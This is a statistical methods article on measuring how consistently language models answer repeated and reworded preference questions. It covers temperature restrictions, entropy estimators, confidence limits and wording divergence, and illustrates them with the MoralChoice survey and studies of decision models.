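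Even so, the two-way formula gives a rough idea of how a background temperature of 0.075 would affect a single-token answer. A model with a 70/30 split at temperature 1 would give the minority answer about once in 80,000 attempts, too rarely for anyone to notice, while a model with a 51/49 split would give it 37% of the time. If this is roughly right, variation at temperature 0 is mainly a sign of a near-tie somewhere in the reply, perhaps between the library and the pool, or between two ways of starting a sentence.

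### What current models allow

Much of the research on answer entropy assumes that the researcher chooses the temperature, but this is no longer possible for many of the newest models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so researchers can't set either model's temperature or read its token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies they accept these settings when reasoning is off. Results from that mode describe the model without reasoning, which most users may never see.

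Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 accepts no temperature other than 1.0, no top-p other than 0.99, and no top-k at all, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the version on Amazon's cloud service. Any other temperature or top-p returns an error, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many providers.

According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, these models also no longer support the usual ways of getting an immediate one-word answer. Researchers could once write the start of the model's reply, such as "My choice is the", and sample the next token, or force the model to call a function whose only input was the answer. Both methods now return an error, as does trying to switch off reasoning. The model determines when and how much to reason, so a hundred replies to one prompt may include some with long reasoning and some with hardly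 any.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the system ignores any custom temperature, top-p or top-k for that later model, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the same of its successor.

A setting that the system ignores is worse for research than one it rejects. The software developer Schmalbach points out in a blog post on Google's change that an old request can still be valid even though its controls no longer work. A script that asks for temperature 0 will run without an error, and the paper based on it will report a temperature that the model did not use. Services like OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through one interface, can add to the problem. According to OpenRouter's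 *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the three settings have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher could therefore send the same "temperature 0" request to ten models, and only some of them would apply it.

For a model that doesn't reason first, a rough way to check whether the system applies the temperature setting is to send the same short-story prompt twenty times at temperature 0. If the replies differ within the first few words, the system is probably ignoring the setting, since rounding differences usually take longer to show. The check doesn't work for a model with hidden reasoning, because the replies may have already diverged during that reasoning.

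Testers can still compare a model's answers to different wordings of a question at its fixed setting, or compare two products as users encounter them. They can also vary the reasoning effort, which OpenRouter describes as the remaining control on Claude Sonnet 5. But effort is no substitute for temperature, because it changes how much the model reasons before answering, and more reasoning could make the answers either more or less alike. If entropy falls at high effort, the model may have found a consideration that settles the question, rather than sampled the same considerations less randomly.

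Google's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash suggests controlling determinism with the thinking level and a *response schema*, a fixed format that the reply must follow. A schema that allows only "library" or "pool" is another forced choice, so it can lower the entropy without making the model's preference between the two any firmer.

If an earlier study found zero entropy at temperature 0 and a new model shows 0.5 bits at its default setting, the settings alone could explain the difference. Matching the temperatures doesn't fully solve this, because the same temperature can produce more randomness in one model than in another. Messina and Scotta's two reference models needed different temperatures, 0.05 and 0.10, to show a similar amount of variation.

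### Matching the setting to the aim

A researcher who wants to predict what users will see should use the same temperature, truncation, reasoning effort and background instructions as the product. If a company's advice tool runs at temperature 0.3, its customers get answers sampled at 0.3, and entropy measured at temperature 1 would overstate or understate how much those answers vary.

Temperature 1, with top-p at 1 and no top-k, is the best choice for describing the model's own distribution, because the software then samples from the model's scores without sharpening or cutting them. Post-training may already have sharpened the scores a great deal, but 1 is the only temperature that adds no further distortion. It also makes results from different studies easier to compare. Dickerson and colleagues used temperature 1 for their kidney scenarios, so a low temperature can't explain the low variation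 they found.

One or a few replies at temperature 0 are enough to find the greedy answer. Repeating the question a thousand times at that setting mostly measures rounding differences on the provider's servers. The near-zero entropy is not evidence of a strong preference, because nearly all questions would produce it, including ones on which the model's answers split 55/45 at temperature 1.

To test a claim that a model firmly favours something, researchers should run the same prompt at several temperatures, say 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. If the entropy is near zero at 0.3 and close to 1 bit at 1, the apparent firmness came from the low temperature. If the model gives the library at least 95% of the time at every temperature up to 1, the results support the claim. Researchers should also record the most common answer at each temperature, since it can change with temperature when the model reasons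 before answering. Scores on attitude scales can also shift, as they did between temperatures 0 and 0.7 in a study of what models report about their own welfare.

For single-token answers, researchers can use the two-way formula to check the measurements in a sweep. A 70/30 split at temperature 1 should become about 84/16 at 0.5. If it is still 70/30, the provider most likely ignored the setting. If the provider allows only one temperature, researchers have to do the sweep on an open model they can run themselves, and the result can't be assumed to hold for the closed model.

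## Choosing the number of samples and reporting the uncertainty

After fixing the categories and settings, a researcher has to decide how many times to ask the question. Small samples make a model look more consistent than it is, and the problem is worst when every reply agrees.

### Why small samples give low entropies

Researchers usually put the observed frequencies into the entropy formula, which gives the *plug-in estimate*. Suppose the model's true split between library and pool is 80/20, so its true entropy is 0.72 bits. Ten replies that split 8 to 2 give that figure. Another ten might split 9 to 1 or 7 to 3, which gives 0.47 or 0.88 bits. The first of these is 0.25 bits too low and the second only 0.16 too high, so the errors don't cancel. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is 0.64 bits for ten replies and 0.55 for five.

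Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the plug-in estimate is too low on average for any distribution, and derive the approximate size of the gap. The average shortfall equals the average *relative entropy* between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities, which measures how far apart the two are. For an answer with true probability p and observed frequency f, the relative entropy includes a term of about (f − p)²/2p, in nats. Over n samples, the average of (f − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so each answer contributes (1 − p)/2n. The probabilities of the K possible answers add up to one, so the total is

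average shortfall ≈ (K − 1)/2n nats

With ten samples, the approximate shortfall is 0.07 bits for two possible answers and 0.29 bits for five. The approximation is rough for small samples. For five replies to the library question, it gives 0.14 bits, while the exact shortfall is 0.17 bits.

The shortfall matters most in comparisons. If one team asks a question ten times and another asks it a hundred times, the first team will on average report lower entropy, even if both use the same model. Arora and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives people use for it. The original study had measured the association as a difference between two plug-in entropies. In Spanish, the association was 20.5% of its maximum by that method and 10.5% by a better one.

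McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias in semantic entropy. They tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 replies as a stand-in for the true value. Plug-in estimates from ten replies were too low on average, partly because small samples miss rare answers. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time is missing from about 60% of ten-reply samples.

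Their remedy borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many answers appear only once in the sample, others probably haven't appeared yet, so the estimate goes up. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, this cut the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69. McCabe and colleagues also point out that sorting mistakes can push the estimate the other way.

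### The Miller–Madow correction

The simplest fix is to add the expected shortfall back. The *Miller–Madow estimate* is the plug-in estimate plus (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For an 8-to-2 split, it is 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79 bits. With very few samples, it can overshoot. For example, it gives 1.12 bits for a 3-to-2 split, although the maximum for two answers is 1 bit.

Sources differ on what K counts. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) uses the number of different answers in the sample. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) does the same for sets of five model completions, where the correction is 0.1 nats if two different answers appear. Under this definition a unanimous sample has K = 1, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at zero. The ecological method, in its standard form, also leaves the estimate at zero, because no answer in a unanimous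 sample appears just once.

*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the correction for cases where the number of possible answers is known. With K = 2, ten unanimous replies get an estimate of 0.07 bits instead of zero. But that figure depends only on K and n. A model that picks the pool once in a million attempts would get the same estimate as one that picks it a quarter of the time but happened not to in these ten. The correction helps least with unanimous or nearly unanimous samples, which are the usual basis for claims of a firm preference.

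### What a unanimous sample rules out

Arana and colleagues note that entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, however many there are. But five matching replies are much weaker evidence of a stable answer than five hundred, and the difference is easy to calculate.

Let q be the probability that the model answers "library". If the replies are independent, the chance that all n of them are "library" is qⁿ. When q is high this happens often, and as q falls it becomes less and less likely. The 95% limit is the value of q at which a unanimous sample would come up only 5% of the time. Setting qⁿ = 0.05 gives q = 0.05^(1/n), so

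upper limit on the probability of any other answer = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unanimous samples | Upper limit on all other answers | Highest compatible entropy, two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.99 bits |
| 6 | 39% | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 26% | 0.83 bits |
| 20 | 14% | 0.58 bits |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.32 bits |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.19 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03 bits |

If ten samples all give the same answer, the measured entropy is zero, but the true entropy could still be about 0.83 bits. A model with that entropy picks the pool about one time in four. Five identical answers barely rule out an even split.

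The limit applies to all the other answers combined, however many there are, but the entropy depends on their number. If the question has five options and the remaining 26% is spread evenly over the other four, the entropy is 1.34 bits.

For more than about 20 samples, 3/n is a good approximation to the limit. (The formula also assumes that the researcher named the answer in advance. If any unanimous result would have counted, a 55/45 model produces one in about 7% of five-reply samples, not 5%. From ten samples on, the difference is negligible.)

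Researchers can also use the formula to plan how many samples to collect. They need 59 replies without an exception to support the claim that a model picks the library at least 95% of the time, and 299 to support a claim of at least 99%. But a model that picks the library 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of picking it in all 59 replies, so it would often fail the test. Allowing one exception raises the number of replies needed for the 95% claim to 93.

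### Intervals for the entropy

A range of plausible values is more informative than a single estimate, but two common ways of computing a range fail when all the samples agree. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, discuss both methods for test scores, where each answer is either right or wrong. The same arithmetic applies to library and pool replies.

The first is the textbook interval for a proportion, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of f(1 − f)/n, where f is the observed share and n is the number of samples. When every sample gives the same answer, f is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval is just the single point 100%. Even when the answers differ, the intervals contain the true value less often than they should. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 data points, the 95% intervals contained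 it only 92.5% of the time.

The second is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws a new sample of n replies from the observed ones, with replacement, computes its entropy, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If nine replies favour the library and one the pool, some new samples have no pool replies and others have two or three, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.88 bits. If all ten favour the library, so does every reply in every new sample, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The result then appears certain because the bootstrap can only reuse answers that have already appeared, even though the model might give others if sampled again. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 data points, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below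 15.

A *Bayesian interval* avoids the problem by starting with a prior, which is a distribution over the library's possible shares before any data are collected. A uniform prior treats all shares from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s library replies out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). The researcher uses standard statistical software to draw thousands of shares from this distribution, computes the entropy of each, and takes the middle 95% of the entropies as the interval.

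Ten unanimous replies give an interval of 72% to 99.8% for the library's share and 0.02 to 0.86 bits for the entropy. The lower end of the entropy interval is above zero only because a uniform prior assigns zero probability to a share of exactly 100%, so the upper end is more informative when replies are unanimous. Even 100 samples give only a loose estimate of the entropy. If 80 of them are library replies, the interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.87 bits.

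Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this method or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that also gives a sensible width when all the data agree. For ten unanimous samples, software for the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives 31% instead of the table's 26%, because a two-sided interval splits its 5% error equally between the two ends.

With more than two options, the prior can matter more than the data. Arora and colleagues give a formula for the average entropy under a Bayesian estimate. For ten unanimous replies and a uniform prior, the formula gives 0.36 bits if the question has two options and 1.21 bits if it has five. The prior gives every listed option some expected share, and ten replies are too few to outweigh it. Grouping the answers as "library" and "anything else" and reporting the limit on the second group avoids this dependence.

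### Whether the samples are independent

All these calculations assume that the replies are independent draws from one answer distribution. A hundred replies can fall far short of that.

If all hundred replies come from one long conversation, the model may repeat its first answer, and the replies then contain little more information than one. Starting a new conversation for each reply prevents this only if no saved memory or notes carry over.

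Stored replies cause a similar problem. Some software keeps the reply to each request and returns it when an identical request arrives, which saves money in ordinary use. A researcher who sends the same prompt a hundred times through such a system gets a hundred copies of one draw. The correct n is then 1, for which the upper limit on other answers is 95%. Fixing the random seed can have the same effect if every request uses the same seed. (Providers also reuse their processing of a repeated prompt. That is harmless, because the model still samples each reply afresh.)

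Copies are easy to spot in long replies. At temperature 1, two independent explanations of several sentences will almost never match word for word, so researchers should save the full text and not just the extracted answer. This check doesn't work for one-word replies. Adding a random code to each prompt would avoid stored replies, but it would also change the prompt, so the result would no longer be a fixed-prompt entropy.

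If the model is updated partway through the test, the replies come from two different distributions. Suppose the old version always picks the library and the new one always picks the pool. A test with half its replies from each version gives an entropy of 1 bit, although each version has an entropy of zero. Recording the time of every request lets the researcher compare the first half of the replies with the second. When two models are being compared, alternating requests between them keeps heavy traffic or a change in the provider's software from affecting only one.

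### Averages that hide split questions

Studies usually ask many questions and report the average entropy. Suppose a model answers 95 questions out of 100 the same way every time and splits evenly between two answers on the other five. Its average entropy is 0.05 bits. A second model that gives a minority answer about once in 180 replies on every question has the same average. The first model has no settled answer on five questions, and those may be the most important ones.

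Arawjo criticizes averaging over repeated runs because it conceals the disagreement on individual items that made the results unstable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from reworded factual questions. On one set, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wordings and by majority vote over all the wordings. Yet the original answer and the majority vote received different grades on 23% of the questions. The score stayed the same because as many questions changed from incorrect to correct as from correct to incorrect.

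Pooling choices from different prompts can cause the opposite error, making settled answers look random. In a test reported in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Qwen3-4B had to choose between investments under a deadline that only the short-term one could meet. It picked the long-term one 47–53% of the time, but its choices depended on the position of the options. The entropy of the pooled choices would be about 1 bit even if the model gave nearly the same answer every time to each exact prompt.

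A study should therefore compute the entropy of each question separately and publish the answer counts, or at least show how many questions fall in each entropy range. The number of questions with zero entropy is a poor substitute because it depends on the sample size. If the true split between two answers were 80/20 on each of 100 questions, about 33 questions would show zero entropy with five samples each, about 11 with ten, and almost certainly none with a hundred.

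When money is short, researchers can ask every question ten times, then ask the questions that got the same answer every time another hundred times. The confidence limit for those questions should use only the later replies, since the first ten were used to select them.

### Other measures of variation

Other measures can also summarise the counts. The *modal share* is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer. *Pairwise disagreement* is the probability that two randomly drawn replies differ, or 1 − Σ p². The *effective number of answers*, 2^H with H in bits, is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

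With two possible answers, modal share, pairwise disagreement, entropy and effective number all carry the same information. For example, a modal share of 0.80 always means a pairwise disagreement of 0.32, an entropy of 0.72 bits and an effective number of 1.65. If the town could also build a park, there would be three possible answers, and the measures could rank models differently.

| Library/pool/park split | Modal share | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy in bits | Effective number of answers |
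|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50/0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 60/20/20 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.37 | 2.59 |
| 70/15/15 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 2.27 |

The 50/50/0 model is the most consistent by entropy, because it never picks the park. It is the least consistent by modal share and falls between the other two models by pairwise disagreement. Entropy gives more weight to uncommon answers than pairwise disagreement does, since pairwise disagreement depends mostly on the common ones. The 70/15/15 split is clearly better evidence that a model favours the library than the 50/50/0 split is, so modal share suits that claim better. Entropy is better for measuring how unpredictable the replies are.

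Small samples affect these measures too. Ten replies from an evenly split model have an average modal share of 0.62, not 0.50. The fraction of differing pairs among the n replies estimates pairwise disagreement correctly on average. But when all the replies agree, this estimate is again zero, so the researcher still needs the upper limit.

Some studies also divide entropy by a maximum value to get a scale from 0 to 1. Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, not of the number of possible labels. With nine paraphrases and three labels, the highest score a question can get is 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate variation.

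## Varying the wording and separating two sources of variation

Even a thousand identical replies show only how a model answers one exact prompt. To find out whether it favours libraries, researchers also have to ask the question in other ways and work out why the answers vary. The answers may vary each time the same wording is repeated, whichever wording is used, or they may be consistent for each wording but differ between wordings.

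### Splitting pooled entropy in two

Suppose a researcher writes six versions of the library question, asks each one many times and averages the six answer distributions. The entropy of that average is the *pooled entropy*, and it always splits exactly into two parts:

pooled entropy = average fixed-prompt entropy + wording divergence

The average fixed-prompt entropy measures how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. The *wording divergence* (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the answer distributions for each wording are from their average.

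The proof is short. Write p(a|w) for the probability of answer a under wording w, and m(a) for the average of these probabilities over all the wordings. The wording divergence D is the average relative entropy between the separate distributions and m:

D = average over w of Σ p(a|w) log₂ (p(a|w) / m(a))

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so each wording contributes Σ p(a|w) log₂ p(a|w) minus Σ p(a|w) log₂ m(a). The first sum is minus the entropy for that wording. In the second sum, log₂ m(a) is the same for every wording, so averaging over wordings replaces p(a|w) with m(a) and gives Σ m(a) log₂ m(a), which is minus the pooled entropy. D is therefore the pooled entropy minus the average fixed-prompt entropy.

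For someone guessing the model's answer, learning which version of the question it received reduces the average surprise at the answer by D bits. D is never negative, and with two possible answers it is at most 1 bit.

The table shows three made-up models, each with a pooled entropy of 1 bit to two decimal places.

| Library/pool split under six wordings | Pooled entropy | Average fixed-prompt entropy | Wording divergence |
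|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 under all six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100/0 under three, 0/100 under three | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95/5 under three, 10/90 under three | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The coin-flipping model in the top row shows no preference under any wording. The model in the middle row is the most misleading case, because a test with any one of the six prompts finds zero entropy, and extra samples only make the result look more certain. Two teams using different wordings could each publish a perfectly repeatable preference, one for the library and one for the pool. The model in the bottom row answers fairly consistently under each wording, but most of its variation still comes from the choice of wording.

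Separating the two parts requires several wordings and several replies to each. Divergence between wordings can't be measured from sixty replies to a single wording. With one reply to each of sixty wordings, the models in the top and middle rows would both split their answers about 30/30, so it would be impossible to tell where the variation comes from.

Small samples inflate the estimated divergence because plug-in entropies are too low on average, and the shortfall is larger for the ten replies to one wording than for all sixty replies together. For the coin-flipping model, the true divergence is zero, but the average estimate is 0.06 bits with ten replies per wording and 0.14 bits with five. To check whether an estimate exceeds what chance would produce, a researcher can shuffle the sixty replies, divide them into six groups of ten, recompute the divergence and repeat this a thousand times.

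The divergence also doesn't show whether the favourite changes from one wording to another. If the library's share is 99% under three wordings and 60% under the other three, the divergence is 0.21 bits, although the library is the favourite under all six. If its share is 75% under three and 25% under the other three, the divergence is slightly lower, at 0.19 bits, yet the pool is the favourite under half the wordings. A study should therefore list the favourite under each wording.

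Low temperatures can greatly inflate the divergence. Suppose that at temperature 1 a single-token answer splits 52/48 between the library and the pool under three wordings, and 48/52 under the other three. The divergence is about 0.001 bits. At temperature 0 the same model always picks the library under the first three wordings and the pool under the other three, so the divergence is 1 bit.

### MoralChoice and its six question forms

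This way of measuring language models comes from MoralChoice, the survey of moral dilemmas by Scherrer and colleagues. Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions. In 687 clear scenarios, one action is obviously better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can wait or can accelerate and hit him. In 680 ambiguous scenarios, neither action is: a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and her child can assist or refuse. (The paper also gives a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

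GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and the team kept those where at least two of three human annotators agreed that one action was clearly preferable. For the ambiguous set, the team wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce more in the same style, and reviewed the results.

The team asked about every scenario in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in both orders. In one template, the model must answer with the letter A or B. In another, it must repeat its chosen action word for word. In the third, it must answer yes or no to "Do you prefer [one action] over [the other]?"

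In May and June 2023, Scherrer and colleagues gave the survey to 28 models from seven organisations, from a model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. They used temperature 1 and a fresh conversation for each question, and collected ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. They then used a set of rules to match each reply to an action, and gave all six forms equal weight.

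They then computed the average fixed-prompt entropy and the *question-form consistency*, which is 1 minus the wording divergence. They treated a model as certain if its average fixed-prompt entropy was below 0.7 bits (about an 80/20 split), and as consistent if its question-form consistency was above 0.6 (a wording divergence below 0.4 bits).

The six forms reveal whether a model always chooses the first option. Such a model answers "A", repeats the first action and answers "yes", so it picks each action in three of the forms. Its fixed-prompt entropy is zero and its wording divergence is 1 bit, as in the middle row of the table.

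Most of the 28 models were certain, but many of those were inconsistent. In the clear scenarios, where one action was obviously better, six small models had unusually high pooled entropies, for two reasons that pooled entropy alone can't distinguish. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, gave fairly firm answers to each form, but the answers changed with the order of the actions and with the template. The other three, one from Google and two from the BigScience project, were about as consistent as other open models but uncertain under every form.

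On the ambiguous scenarios, most models had high pooled entropies, but seven, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3, averaged only 0.7 bits. Pooled entropy is the sum of the two parts, so neither part can have averaged more than 0.7 bits for these models. Four of the models with the lowest entropies also tended to favour the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair.

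Scherrer and colleagues write that models that are certain but inconsistent seem to hold particular beliefs, but that any interpretation of those beliefs "lack[s] robustness" because the answers depend on the form of the question.

The thresholds are lenient. A model that always picks one action in three forms and chooses between the two actions equally often in the other three has an average fixed-prompt entropy of 0.5 bits and a divergence of 0.31 bits, so it would count as both certain and consistent. The scores are also averages over hundreds of scenarios, which can hide individual scenarios where the model is uncertain or inconsistent.

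Refusals complicate the scores too. The prompts told the models not to refuse, and the team discarded any refusals that occurred. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, they counted that form as a 50/50 split. So a model that always picked the same action in five forms and always refused in the sixth would get a pooled entropy of 0.41 bits, of which 0.25 bits would be wording divergence. Refusals were rare for most models but more common for a few, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

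All 28 models are now obsolete, so the results don't describe current ones. The method still works for any model that a researcher can question repeatedly.

### Choosing the wordings

Scherrer and colleagues point out that nobody has a natural distribution of the ways people ask a question, so the analyst has to choose one to average over, and different choices can lead to different conclusions.

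If a model always picks the first option, the researcher's set of wordings alone determines both the pooled entropy and the divergence. Both are zero if all six wordings list the library first, 0.65 bits if one lists the pool first, and 1 bit if three do.

Option order is the easiest feature to balance. With two options, each should come first in half the prompts. With more, a researcher can rotate the list so that every option appears once in every position. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) did this in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* with 41 open models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. If a model chooses the same option throughout a full rotation, it chooses each letter once. So if it chooses some letters more often than others overall, the difference must come from questions where its choice of option changed.

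Ok and colleagues prove that this unevenness, measured as a standard deviation, equals the *flip rate* times the *positional skew*. The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters.

Suppose one model changes its choice on 40% of two-option questions when the options are swapped, picking the first position in 60% of those cases and the second in 40%. Another changes its choice on only 8% of questions but always picks the first position when it does. Both choose the first position 54% of the time overall, so that figure alone doesn't show that order decides five times as many questions for the first model as for the second.

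The results also depend on how the wordings are weighted. If five wordings differ only in punctuation and the sixth is quite different, equal weights give one way of asking five-sixths of the total. A researcher who wants to predict what users will see should weight the wordings by how often people use them. Equal weights are better for testing whether a preference survives rewording, provided the wordings differ substantially from one another.

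Every version of the question must have the same meaning, so that a careful person could not reasonably answer two versions differently. Swapping the options, relabelling them or changing the layout meets this standard. Adding the cost of the pool or telling the model that it represents a swimming club does not, because if the answer then changes, the model may simply be responding to relevant information.

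Small differences in wording can also change the question. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) invited models to talk about any topic they liked and also asked what they would *most* like to talk about. They note that the questions differ, because "most" requires a ranking. Similarly, two of MoralChoice's templates ask what the model would do, while the third asks which action it prefers. A police officer might prefer not to report a friend for theft but do it anyway.

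The yes-or-no template can also make indifference look like a change of preference. An indifferent model could correctly answer "no" both when asked whether it prefers the library to the pool and when asked whether it prefers the pool to the library. If the researcher counts each "no" as a vote for the other option, the model's choice appears to reverse with the order, and the wording divergence is 1 bit even though the model's answers were consistent.

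Faghih and colleagues used both models and people to check a large set of paraphrases. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite factual and mathematical questions, then dropped versions that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier tested whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

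Even with these checks, up to 47% of the paraphrase sets received conflicting answers, depending on the model and dataset. The 13 models were mostly old or small. The team also used deterministic decoding, with one reply per wording, so some of the conflicts may be near-ties in which a small change in wording tipped the answer. Sampling several replies per wording at temperature 1 would show how many conflicts were near-ties.

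### Option order and paraphrase in newer models

Evidence from newer models is mixed. Some give very consistent answers to a repeated prompt but change them when the order of the options changes. For others, reordering the options changes the answers little more than rerunning the same prompt does.

The clearest examples of repeatable but fragile answers come from *decision models*, which choose from a list of options without writing any text. One of them is Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Jev, twelve imitations from other developers and six general-purpose language models on 1,700 difficult exam questions with 4 to 32 options. They sent every question eight times with the options in the original order, and compared the results with those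 from eight different orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones.

With the order fixed, the two versions of Jev chose the same option all eight times on 84.9% and 83.6% of the questions, more often than any of the general-purpose models did. When the order was varied, the share of questions on which their choices changed at least once rose from about 15% and 16% to about 41% and 42%.

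The twelve imitations came even closer to the middle row of the table. With the order fixed, they chose the same option all eight times on 91.9–100% of questions, and AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 never changed an answer. But when the order varied, that model went wrong at least once on 23.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly. For the other eleven, the figure was between 30.0% and 64.2%.

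Their high repeatability is unsurprising because the researchers always took the option with the highest probability. As at temperature 0, a small effect of position can then change which option is chosen when one is only slightly more probable than another.

For the general-purpose models, changing the order raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over plain repetition. These models included the closed models Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all at low reasoning effort. Some of the general-purpose models were already unstable under repetition. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answer on 46.3% of questions when the prompt stayed the same and on 51.1% when the order varied. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed theirs on 18% and 17% under repetition.

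Repeating one prompt would therefore reveal much of the instability in most of the general-purpose models, but would miss most of it in Jev and its imitations.

But a small rise doesn't prove that the wording divergence is small. Song and colleagues counted a question as changed if even one of the eight answers differed. Suppose a model splits its answers 50/50 in the original order and 90/10 in another. Repeating the original order will almost certainly make the question count as changed, so the new order's effect adds nothing to the total. The study also made only one request for each new order, so its results can't separate the two parts of the entropy for any single question.

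In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found much more stability in a different task. They compared Jev with other models used as judges, which decide, for example, which of two responses is better or whether the evidence supports an answer. For each of 48 examples, they repeated the same request twice and sent one version with reworded instructions. Jev changed none of its 96 repeated decisions and four of its 48 decisions on the reworded requests. No other judge changed more than four when the instructions were reworded. With only 48 examples, four changes are compatible with a true rate of change from roughly 2% to 20%.

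Li and colleagues ran a much larger test of order, reversing the two responses in 1,850 pairs. Jev's verdict changed on 3.7% of pairs in an ordinary set and 11.1% in a harder set. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 1.5% and 0.9%. Jev chose the first response close to half the time in both sets, so its overall position rate did not reflect these changes. On the 39 harder pairs where its verdict changed, Jev picked the first response both times in 14 cases and the second both times in 25. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has likewise found that rewording barely changes the answers of several frontier models from 2026.

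The two studies of Jev differ in the number of options and in difficulty, and difficulty probably explains much of the gap. Song and colleagues found that, on one exam set, Jev's answers changed with the order on 27.5–31.0% of easy questions and more than 60% of hard ones. Li and colleagues found that reversing the responses changed 46% of the verdicts to which Jev had assigned a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 with a probability of at least 0.9.

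Other models show the same pattern. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mostly on questions where a model's two leading options had similar probabilities. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, a small open decision model, on 951 questions. Reordering the options changed 54% of its answers in the third of questions where it was least confident, and 8% in the third where it was most confident.

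If the same holds for questions of preference, a model that is nearly indifferent between the library and the pool will often choose based on the order of the options, while a model with a strong preference usually won't. A reversal would then be a sign of a weak preference or none.

Stability under reordering can have other causes. Overall, Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of the questions. After Khan and L trained it on 2,818 further examples with the options shuffled, the rate fell to 7.2%, compared with 11.4% after training on the same examples without shuffling. They also trained a version that processes the options in parallel and gives them the same position codes, which cut the rate to 0.5%. That model can barely react to order, so it would pass an order test even if its preferences were very weak.

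Researchers can also create stability when they process the answers. In one common correction, they ask a question with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiply the two probabilities for each option, and pick the option with the highest product. Ok and colleagues found that this made the answers stable for about a third of the questions where they had changed, some of them because the correction picked the same wrong option every time. A study that applies such a correction should also report how often the answers changed before it.

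### Rewording a welfare questionnaire

Tests of preference and welfare have the same problem, but they have no answer key to show which version of the reply is right. Tagliabue and Dung asked whether several possible measures of a language model's welfare agree with one another. They consider how one could measure welfare if models had it, without assuming that they do, and treat preference satisfaction as a proxy.

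In their first experiment, they asked Claude models what they would like to discuss, using three open-ended prompts, each sent 100 times at temperature 1. They then placed each model in a text-based virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters on one theme: the model's stated interests, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. They shuffled the themes between rooms for every session, and the model toured all four rooms before choosing. In some conditions, they also attached costs and rewards to the choices. The models' stated preferences generally correlated with their choices, although the match was closer for some models and conditions than for others.

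In the second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung tested whether models' answers stayed stable when the wording of the prompt changed. They adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure well-being in people, covering autonomy, control over one's surroundings, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Models completed it under different versions of the prompt that did not change what the questions meant.

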